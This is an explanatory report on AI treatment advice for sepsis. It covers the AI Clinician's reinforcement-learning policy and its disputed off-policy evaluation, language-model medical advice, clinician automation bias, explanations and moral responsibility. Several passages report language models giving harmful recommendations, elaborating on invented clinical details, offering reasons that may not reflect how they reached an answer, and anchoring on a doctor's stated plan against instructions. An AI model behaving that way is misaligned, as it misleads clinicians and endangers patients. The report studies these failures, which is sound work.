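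Suppose that in some state, low-dose norepinephrine leads to survival for 80 percent of patients and death for 20 percent, all within the next window. Its value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If a large volume of fluid leads to 70 percent survival, its value is 40, and the better policy picks norepinephrine. An earlier state that always leads to this one then has a value of 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, before adding any other rewards. A death on the third day can therefore lower the value of a decision made on the first.

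To find the best policy, the program starts with a random one and calculates the value of every state under it. It then changes the action in each state to the one with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats this until the policy stops changing.

Confounding enters through T, because its probabilities are calculated by counting what happened to patients whose doctors chose a given treatment. If the doctors were reacting to a factor outside the 48 variables, the counts mix that factor's effect with the treatment's, and no later step in the calculation can separate them.

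Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI policy from different groupings of the data, chose the one with the best cautious estimate of its value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. In those units, they estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' actual decisions. The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, and would have raised the share of time patients spent on a vasopressor from 17 to 30 percent.

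With rewards of +100 and −100, an average of 84.5 is possible only if at most about 8 percent of patients die. In the test data, 16.4 percent died in hospital. Taken at face value, the estimate means that different doses of two familiar treatments would cut deaths by roughly half or more. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians react to such advice, cites a similar projection for models of this type, a fall in mortality from about 13 percent to about 5 percent. Yet Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. An effect this large would be extraordinary, so whether it is believable depends heavily on how they estimated it.

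### Estimating the results of a policy nobody followed

No doctor in those 128 units was following the AI Clinician, so its value was estimated by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform.

The usual method is importance sampling. It searches the records for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have advised, and gives them extra weight to stand in for everyone else. A patient's weight is a product with one term for each decision:

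w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) ÷ π_doctors(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) ÷ π_doctors(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π_new is the probability that the new policy takes the action the patient received, and π_doctors is the probability that doctors took it in that state. Suppose the policy always recommends the same treatment in a given state, and a patient received the recommended treatment in all three of her windows in the unit. If doctors chose that treatment in half, a quarter and half of such cases, her weight is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, and her survival or death counts sixteen times. If her doctors departed from the policy even once, her weight would be zero, because π_new would be zero for that decision.

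Long stays make this much worse. The average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data was 13 windows. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, the chance that they agree on 13 decisions in a row is 1 in 8,192. Of the 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 windows, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action fully matched only 167 patients.

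With so few patients left, one death more or less can change the estimate substantially. Gottesman and colleagues found that the simplest estimators gave results many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted versions rescale the weights, which produces more believable results but introduces a bias. Gottesman and colleagues warn that extreme results from the simple estimators should also lower confidence in the weighted ones.

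Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version. They also softened the AI policy for the test, so that it took its preferred action 99 percent of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1 percent of the time. This kept every patient's weight above zero. But if that 1 percent is spread evenly, a single disagreement shrinks a patient's weight more than 2,000-fold relative to an agreement on an equally common action, so patients whose treatment matched the AI's preferred actions would still dominate the result.

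A simulator can show how misleading such estimates are, because researchers can run the policy in it and see what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag learned a sepsis policy from simulated records, then evaluated it with weighted importance sampling and with a model of the disease learned from the same records. The estimates were optimistic, but the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. If anything, the failure is more worrying because the simulation was much simpler than real sepsis.

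*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a further weakness in the comparison with doctors. These models represent the doctors' policy as a set of frequencies. If doctors gave norepinephrine to 40 percent of patients in a state, the model estimates the value of their policy as though they had picked those patients at random. Doctors actually choose using information that the state leaves out, so they may achieve better outcomes than the software even when the software has the higher estimated value.

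### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The most direct criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They started from a result in the original paper, where Komorowski and colleagues had also estimated the value of never giving anyone fluid or vasopressors. In most of their 500 versions, this policy scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation method was faulty.

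Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that importance sampling discards everyone who received a drug when it evaluates the no-drug policy, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's score, because that policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They were right about the no-drug policy, and Gottesman and colleagues, whose co-authors include three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found the same effect in their own data. Their argument about the AI policy is less convincing. It shows that the policy differs from giving nothing, but the patients whose treatment matched it could still be unusually healthy for other reasons.

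Jeter and colleagues also objected that the evaluation largely leaves out the hard cases. When a patient dies despite excellent care, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no effect on the AI policy's score if the policy would have chosen a different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that little can be inferred wherever the two policies differ, whichever was right, and that they saw no sign of a bias towards less sick patients. They accepted that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem". A recommendation is most useful when it differs from what the doctor would have done, but those cases have the least evidence.

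They had a stronger answer on how far the software's recommendations depart from ordinary practice. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of past decisions matched the recommended action, so the software was mostly choosing among things doctors already did. In the other 237 states, no more than 5 percent matched. A clinician using the software would need to know which kind of state the patient was in.

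The model's developers, Komorowski and colleagues, had the stronger argument about what to reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the model to be rewarded for reaching short-term goals, such as a normal blood pressure, and feared that it would otherwise learn odd behavior. Komorowski and colleagues pointed to trials in which improving a short-term measurement did not improve survival, or made it worse. Some later models reward both short-term goals and survival.

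Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the work, and printed the chart of a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version of the software recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence because they used their own model, with one-hour windows, and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues, who had not yet released their code, fairly objected that one chart from a different model shows little about theirs.

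As further evidence, the original paper reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. This pattern is easy to misread as support for the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U shape when they plotted their own learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three plots were indistinguishable.

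This happens because most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose given is therefore roughly the dose given, and sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The plot had another flaw, which Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged. It counted a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less as a perfect match.

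The two sides came closest to agreement on explanation. The AI Clinician's developers had ranked variables by how well they predicted whether the software would recommend each drug, and had described its decisions as clinically interpretable. In their reply, they agreed that this ranking does not explain the advice for an individual patient. The doctor in the septic-shock case could learn that blood pressure generally helps predict the software's recommendations, but not why it recommends norepinephrine for this woman.

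The developers also called the work a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device, and said that it needed prospective testing.

### What goes wrong inside a four-hour window

Patients in septic shock can change within minutes, and Jeter and colleagues gave an example of how a four-hour summary can hide this. A patient's blood pressure plummets, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within the same four hours. The average may look normal. The record then shows a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor, and a model may learn that this is sensible treatment.

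A state should describe what the doctor knew before acting, but a summary of the whole time window also includes later measurements, some of which the treatment has already changed. At the bedside, the software has only the earlier measurements. Komorowski and colleagues disclosed a related problem. The records timed blood tests by when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician had some results before the doctors could have seen them.

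In *Off by a Beat*, Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues study how such timing errors, which they call temporal misalignment, affect sepsis treatment models. The errors could also affect many later sepsis models that copied the AI Clinician's four-hour windows.

Shorter windows are an obvious remedy. Sun and Tang, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared window lengths and found that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best overall performance and stability when they held their model of doctors' behaviour constant. The pattern changed with a different set-up. Shorter windows also leave fewer patients whose treatment matches a new policy at every decision, because there are more decisions to match. Three days contain 18 four-hour windows but 72 one-hour ones.

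*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, found that a model trained on any fixed schedule adapted poorly when the timing became unpredictable. This is a problem because real doctors act at irregular intervals. The usual retrospective tests could not detect the weakness, because researchers had cut the test data into the same regular windows as the training data. A good score on these tests could therefore help to justify a clinical trial of an unsafe policy.

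### A narrower question about vasopressin

Some researchers have since given reinforcement learning a smaller task. In septic shock, doctors often add vasopressin as a second vasopressor when norepinephrine alone is not enough, but nobody has established the best time to add it. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from 3,608 patients at California hospitals to decide when to start vasopressin. They then tested the resulting rule on records from other American hospitals.

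The rule would have started vasopressin in more patients than doctors did (87 percent versus 31 percent) and at lower doses of norepinephrine. After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were about 19 percent lower when the doctors' decision had resembled the rule's.

A yes-or-no decision about one drug is much easier to evaluate than 25 dose combinations, since far more patients will have received the advised treatment. The result also held outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. But the study was retrospective, and it could adjust only for recorded differences. The doctors who waited may have had reasons they didn't record. The size of the proposed change is another reason for caution, because more than half of all patients would receive a drug that their doctors had decided against or never considered. The rule is simple enough to compare directly with usual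 care in a randomised trial.

Researchers still evaluate broader sepsis recommenders with the older methods. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) again used weighted importance sampling, this time on 6,928 patients from a newer version of the Boston database. Its reward function combined survival with short-term changes in organ function. When Hadweh and colleagues reviewed the AI Clinician's results in 2025, no prospective trial had confirmed them.

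The norepinephrine recommendation in the septic-shock case therefore means only that, among past patients with similar recorded measurements, those who received an early vasopressor and less fluid appear from the records to have done better. This is a reason to consider the option seriously, particularly as the guideline allows it, but it does not establish that the drug would improve this woman's chances.

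### Treatment advice from a language model

If the doctor types the same question into a large language model, the model builds an answer from likely next words. It has no list of patient states and no estimate of survival under each dose. Its answer may closely follow the treatment guideline, because the text such models learn from includes guidelines and discussion of them.

This gives language models an advantage over the AI Clinician. Published medical writing includes the results of randomised trials, so the models' advice can draw on evidence free of confounding by indication. Language models can also take account of details that a table of 48 variables would leave out, such as a note that the patient had chemotherapy last week. They can also set out the arguments for each option in words the doctor can check.

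A language model's statement that early norepinephrine "reduces mortality" may repeat a trial result, overstate a weak one or be plausible but made up. The wording is equally confident in each case, so it doesn't show how well supported the claim is. If the doctor asks for reasons, the model generates them in the same way, and they may not be what produced the first answer.

In *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), Wu and colleagues measured how often medical advice from language models could harm patients. They gave 31 models 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice, and had experts rate the possible actions for benefit and harm. In about 22 percent of cases, the worst models made recommendations that could cause severe harm. Yet the best models scored higher on safety than the generalist doctors who took the same test.

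In about three quarters of the errors, the model left out something the patient needed. A doctor may find these harder to spot than a wrong dose, because the missing item never appears on the screen. The cases did not come from intensive care, where the facts change by the hour, and developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what a doctor would see today.

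Advice also depends on the record a model receives. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) gave six models 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that does not exist. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82 percent of their answers. Instructing them to rely only on established clinical information lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent. Real charts are unlikely to contain fictional diseases, but copied-forward diagnoses and entries in the wrong patient's notes are familiar hospital errors, and a model could build on them in the same way.

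Language models have also shown promise in work closely related to treatment. Researchers at the University of California San Diego used them to assess the care that emergency patients with severe sepsis had already received. UC San Diego Health's *Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (2026) reports that this made the assessments more timely and efficient. Assessing past care is easier than recommending treatment, because the record is complete and no patient is waiting for a decision.

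In the septic-shock case, the record may well be incomplete. Suppose an ambulance crew gave the woman a litre of fluid on the way to the hospital and nobody entered it. Given only her chart, which records a different litre, a language model could apply the guideline correctly and recommend a further 1.1 litres, even though she has already had most of that amount.

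## What happens when a clinician reviews a recommendation

Hospitals usually rely on the doctor to catch a tool's mistakes, such as the litre of fluid missing from the woman's chart. He has to notice the recommendation, form or recall his own view, compare the two, look for evidence that could settle any disagreement, and then act, and he can go wrong at each step.

### Where a review breaks down

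Staff can overlook a true alert because of alert fatigue, but they can also miss a problem because no alert appeared. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of the second kind of error. Ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without software that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. The study was small and included unusually many software errors, but it suggests that readers searched less thoroughly when they saw no mark. A doctor might likewise be slower to suspect sepsis in a patient who has not set off an alert.

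Forming an independent view is harder once a clinician has seen the recommendation. The doctor in the septic-shock case had already planned to give another litre of fluid, so he could compare that plan with the software's advice. A colleague who sees the advice first may never work out what she would have done without it.

Clinicians may be unable to compare a recommendation with their own plan if the software gives it in unfamiliar terms. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues showed clinicians recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Some were for 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician said was "like sprinkling water on her". The figure came from the model's preset dose levels, so it gave little information about what this patient needed.

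More evidence is often available at the bedside. Raising a patient's legs sends blood back to the heart and helps show whether more fluid would raise her blood pressure, and an ultrasound scan can show how well the heart is filling. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study mentioned wanting bedside information that the software did not have. A rushed doctor may skip these checks, particularly if he assumes the software has already accounted for everything important.

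Even a careful doctor may act on only part of the advice. If he starts norepinephrine and also gives the full litre, the woman receives a treatment that neither he nor the software proposed. The software's estimate for the plan it recommended does not apply to this combination.

### Automation bias, anchoring and unwarranted rejection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. It includes acting on wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the software did not flag it (an omission error). Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure or opinion one sees. Unwarranted rejection, the opposite of automation bias, is dismissing advice that the evidence supports.

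Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias in an experiment that Sánchez reviews. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The drop may differ in size in practice, because mammography software in clinical use is wrong far less often and no patient's care depended on the answers in the experiment. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm whether doctors thought it came from AI or from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people take advice in general.

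Other experiments have found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Their average performance improved with AI, but they gave up correct estimates after seeing wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7 percent. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

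The share of all decisions in which doctors give in to wrong advice can understate how often they do so when the software is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 736 questions in total, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. They gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice 17 times, or in about 2 percent of all their decisions. But the doctors were initially right and the model wrong in only 48 cases, so they gave in in about 35 percent of those cases. When they were wrong and the model was right, they failed to adopt its answer at a similar rate, 36 percent.

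Researchers often measure the pull of advice by how far people move towards it:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 1,000 millilitres of fluid, the software recommends 200, and he settles on 600. He has moved 400 of the 800 millilitres between the two plans, so the weight he gave the advice is 0.5. Meeting the advice halfway is sensible if it is independent of his own estimate and about as reliable. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move only about 30 percent of the way on average, although family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk moved 54 percent.

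### Time pressure, alarms and the order of advice

Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images. Under time pressure, the pathology experts did not accept wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors when they accepted it, and they gave more weight to the AI's estimates. Relying more on software is reasonable when one's own estimate is rushed, and the AI reduced the effect of time pressure on average performance. But relying on it more also left the experts more exposed to its mistakes. Other researchers have found that people rely less on automation when time is short, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how easily people can check the advice.

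Alarms compete for the limited attention clinicians need to check recommendations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an older analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people under mental strain are especially likely to skip checking automated advice. A nurse dealing with several alarms may therefore accept a plausible dose suggestion without checking it, and alert fatigue may lead her to dismiss the next sepsis alert. A heavy alarm load could plausibly increase both automation bias and unwarranted rejection on the same shift.

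Having doctors decide before they see an AI's advice is an obvious defence against anchoring, but in one study doctors who did this scored no better than those who saw the advice first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written diagnostic cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82 percent after revising their answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 percentage points.

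That result does not show that anchoring is harmless. Working alone, the model scored about as well as the assisted doctors, so being pulled towards its answers usually helped. If the advice is often wrong, doctors who see it first will do worse.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the model anchored on the doctor's answer, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. If the doctor in the septic-shock case tells a language model that he plans to give another litre and asks for a second opinion, its agreement may partly result from his having stated his plan.

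### How intensive care clinicians used a sepsis recommender

Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study is older but closer to the septic-shock case. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians, 18 of them doctors, to choose fluid and vasopressor treatment for four real past patients while thinking aloud. The clinicians made the first decision without AI and the second with a written AI recommendation. For the third, the recommendation came with a chart of the patient features behind it, and for the fourth, it came with a comparison of five possible treatments instead.

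The researchers chose moments when the software disagreed with common practice. One patient was a 76-year-old woman with low blood pressure who was on a ventilator. The software recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids, whereas most of the senior doctors who assessed her without AI chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor.

Clinicians chose the software's exact combination in about 33 percent of decisions without its advice and 42 percent with it. Their agreement with the senior doctors' majority choice fell from 63 to 50 percent. Neither change was statistically significant in this small study, and results differed greatly between individuals.

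| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often adopted one part, such as the drug, dose or timing, and changed or rejected the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it fully in some cases and set it aside in others |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

Clinicians who negotiated were more open to unexpected advice when the patient seemed fairly stable, and more likely to keep to their own plan when the patient was deteriorating. This complicates the idea that urgency makes people defer to machines. A recommender may therefore have the least influence in the emergencies where its developers hope to save lives.

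Eight clinicians expected the software to follow the treatment guideline, and some lost confidence when it did not. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said, although the guideline allows for variation between patients. By contrast, one of the two clinicians who always accepted some of the advice treated a higher score on the treatment chart as evidence of better outcomes, but the scores were the model's own estimates, which are vulnerable to confounding by indication.

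Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients, so the study cannot show who was right to accept or reject the advice. Doctors in the study most often followed part of the advice, which a simple record of whether they "followed the AI" would miss.

### What an explanation can reveal

Many developers add explanations to help clinicians judge a model's advice. A feature-importance display lists the inputs that contributed most to an output, often as a bar chart. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. A separate program usually produces these explanations after the prediction, as an approximation of what the model did. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

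For the woman in septic shock, a feature-importance display might show that low blood pressure and a high lactate level contributed most to the norepinephrine recommendation. Both findings are real and relevant, but the display would look just as convincing if the model had overestimated norepinephrine's benefit because it learned from confounded records. The display shows which inputs the model used, but it doesn't show whether the treatment will help, which the doctor needs to know. A heat map has a similar limit, since a model can respond to the right part of an X-ray and still identify the wrong disease.

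In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, the feature chart showed why the software had assigned a patient to one of its 750 states, but not why patients in that state should receive the recommended treatment. One clinician could not see why low blood urea should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Clinicians rated the software as more useful when it came with the feature chart, but they did not follow its advice more often. Because they all saw the versions in the same order, growing familiarity with the software may partly explain the higher ratings.

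The best-known test of AI explanations that accompany wrong advice is also from 2023. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, as The Hospitalist reported. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to establish each person's usual accuracy (HealthDay News, 2023). Others came with predictions from either a standard model or one the researchers had made systematically biased, and about half the participants also saw explanations.

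According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the no-AI baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions. Explanations did not prevent this drop, although one of their main purposes is to expose biased models.

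Even with good advice, explanations may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map, a further gain that was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but its researchers tested only correct advice, so anything that made people agree with the advice more often would have improved accuracy.

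Language models offer a newer kind of explanation, a list of sources that a doctor can at least read. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether each source supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Sources helped doctors accept good advice, but they also appeared to make bad advice harder to resist. The numbers are small, and some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

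Explanations may be more useful before clinicians start using a tool. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables. Examining the model revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Such visits can predict death without causing it, and a change in visiting habits would make the predictions wrong. An analyst with time to examine the whole model can find a problem like this more easily than a doctor who has a few minutes to review a prediction for one patient.

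### Skill after routine use

Reviewing advice also depends on skills that clinicians may lose if they stop using them. In a 2025 study reported by Sánchez, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to detect growths. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

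A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study did not assign AI use at random. The patients or other aspects of the clinics' work may have changed between the two periods. The study also cannot show whether any loss of skill lasts.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors showed no lasting gain or loss.

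Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. But several of the inexperienced doctors in their trial did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, links training with AI to better performance later.

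This is weak evidence for predicting skill loss in intensive care. Colonoscopy repeats the same visual search, and researchers can count what each doctor finds. Choosing between fluid and norepinephrine draws on examination, physiology and the patient's response over several hours, and researchers have no comparable count of correct decisions. Intensive care doctors could still lose skill, because a doctor who always waits for a suggested dose gets less practice at estimating one, and may be less able to spot a bad suggestion or manage when the software fails. A slow decline would be harder to detect than a fall in the number of polyps found.

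### When clinicians do better with AI

AI often improves clinicians' work despite these problems. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported mammography found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. In a randomised colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial gained nothing from AI, so results from one group of doctors may not hold for another.

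Results with language models are more mixed. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. In Everett and colleagues' later trial, doctors scored 75 percent without AI and 82 to 85 percent with it. The AI they used set out where its reasoning agreed and disagreed with theirs, which may have helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial, on treatment and other patient-care decisions, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also improved, from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

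These gains depend heavily on how often the advice is right when the doctor is wrong. Given how often the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study changed their answers, AI would lower their accuracy only if correct doctors received wrong advice nearly twice as often as mistaken doctors received right advice. A good model is unlikely to do that badly overall, but it could for a particular group of patients. Jabbour and colleagues' study of a biased model shows how much damage consistently wrong advice can do.

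Sánchez suggests the other difference is how easily a clinician can check the output. A doctor can look again at a marked polyp in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. A doctor can therefore have a more accurate model available and still not know when to believe it. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than simply dividing tools into good and bad. Training may help doctors check advice, although in one trial wrong suggestions still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of it.

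Intensive care doctors can check some software outputs more fully than others. When software marks signs of lung injury on a chest X-ray, the doctor can look at the image again. When it recommends norepinephrine for a patient, the doctor can partly check the recommendation by confirming her blood pressure, looking for unrecorded fluid and testing whether she responds when her legs are raised. But the doctor cannot determine from those checks whether early norepinephrine will make her more likely to survive.

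## Whether clinicians can fairly be held morally responsible

Suppose the doctor starts norepinephrine as recommended, and the woman develops a dangerous heart rhythm that leaves her with brain damage. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm like this. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew what they were doing and what it might lead to, or was able to find out. The control condition requires that they were able to act differently in a way that could have prevented the harm.

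### Knowledge and control at the bedside

The doctor easily meets part of each condition. He knew that norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm, nobody forced him to order it, and the guideline gave him an alternative. But a doctor who gives a reasonable treatment isn't to blame every time a known side effect occurs. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety that uses the AI Clinician as its example, notes that even a single blood pressure target for all sepsis patients no longer seems appropriate. Because the right treatment is so uncertain, a bad outcome is weak evidence that the doctor chose wrongly.

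If the recommendation was mistaken, the doctor's share of the blame depends on the kind of mistake.

| What went wrong | Could the doctor have known? | Could he have prevented the harm? | Who else could have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool used an old reading, and her blood pressure had since recovered | Yes, by looking at the monitor | Yes | The hospital, which runs the data feed |
| Her record left out a history of heart rhythm problems | Perhaps, by telephoning her husband | Perhaps | Whoever took her history |
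| The tool grouped her with patients who differed from her in an important way | No | Only if he had rejected the advice for another reason | The developer |
| The hospital never tested the tool on its own patients | Yes, by asking | Partly, by giving the advice less weight | The hospital |

A doctor is at fault for ignoring a bedside monitor, but not for how software groups patients if the doctor cannot see how it does so. Doctors can still be blamed for some kinds of ignorance. If a hospital had warned staff about delayed readings at a briefing, a doctor who skipped it could not use not knowing about the delays as an excuse.

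Control also comes in degrees. The doctor had the authority to reject the recommendation but only a few minutes to find a reason to, and clinicians often fail to notice that advice is wrong even when it comes with an explanation. That authority gives him little control if he has no fair chance of knowing when to use it.

### What he owes even if he is not to blame

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes culpability, or deserving blame for wrongdoing, from moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. This duty doesn't depend on having done anything wrong. When the woman's husband arrives, the doctor owes him an account of what happened, including the part the software played. He must also treat the complication and report any suspected fault, so that the same thing doesn't happen to the next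 patient.

AI can make it harder for clinicians to fulfil their duty to explain, even when nobody is harmed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because they lie inside an opaque system. In the septic-shock case, if the doctor told the husband "the computer recommended it", he would explain how the decision came about but not justify it. He could justify it by saying, for instance, that the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low, that more fluid might have harmed her lungs and that the guideline allows an early vasopressor. If he has no such reasons, the decision was already flawed before the harm occurred.

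### Why relying on a tool is still a decision

The simplest argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they choose to rely on the software. A doctor who follows a colleague's telephone advice without examining the patient has made a choice, and so has one who follows a program's advice. Clinicians decide how much weight to give the advice, what to check first and whether to stop the treatment if the patient gets worse.

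A second argument is based on the patient's trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot answer for what it does. The woman is sedated and cannot choose her treatment, so she depends on the people who have taken charge of her care. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* concludes that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to a tool that cannot make ethical judgements.

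That conclusion holds for the tool, but it does not make the clinician solely responsible. The people who built the software and the managers who installed it are also moral agents. They made choices that affected this patient, and she depended on them without knowing who they were.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The best-known challenge to blaming anyone at all is *The responsibility gap*, by the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004). He argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can in principle predict its future behaviour, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. On his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

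Matthias's argument doesn't fit the AI Clinician well. The system's policy was a fixed list of actions, one for each patient state, and its developers could have printed the list and asked intensive care doctors to review it. However, they lacked good evidence about which actions were right. The argument fits large language models better, since nobody can list their answers in advance. Even then, a developer can foresee that some answers will be dangerously wrong without knowing which ones, and anyone who knowingly releases such a product bears some responsibility.

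Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that AI can leave gaps in culpability, but they trace part of the problem to an older one that political theorists call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a bad result, each may have a legitimate excuse. They worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

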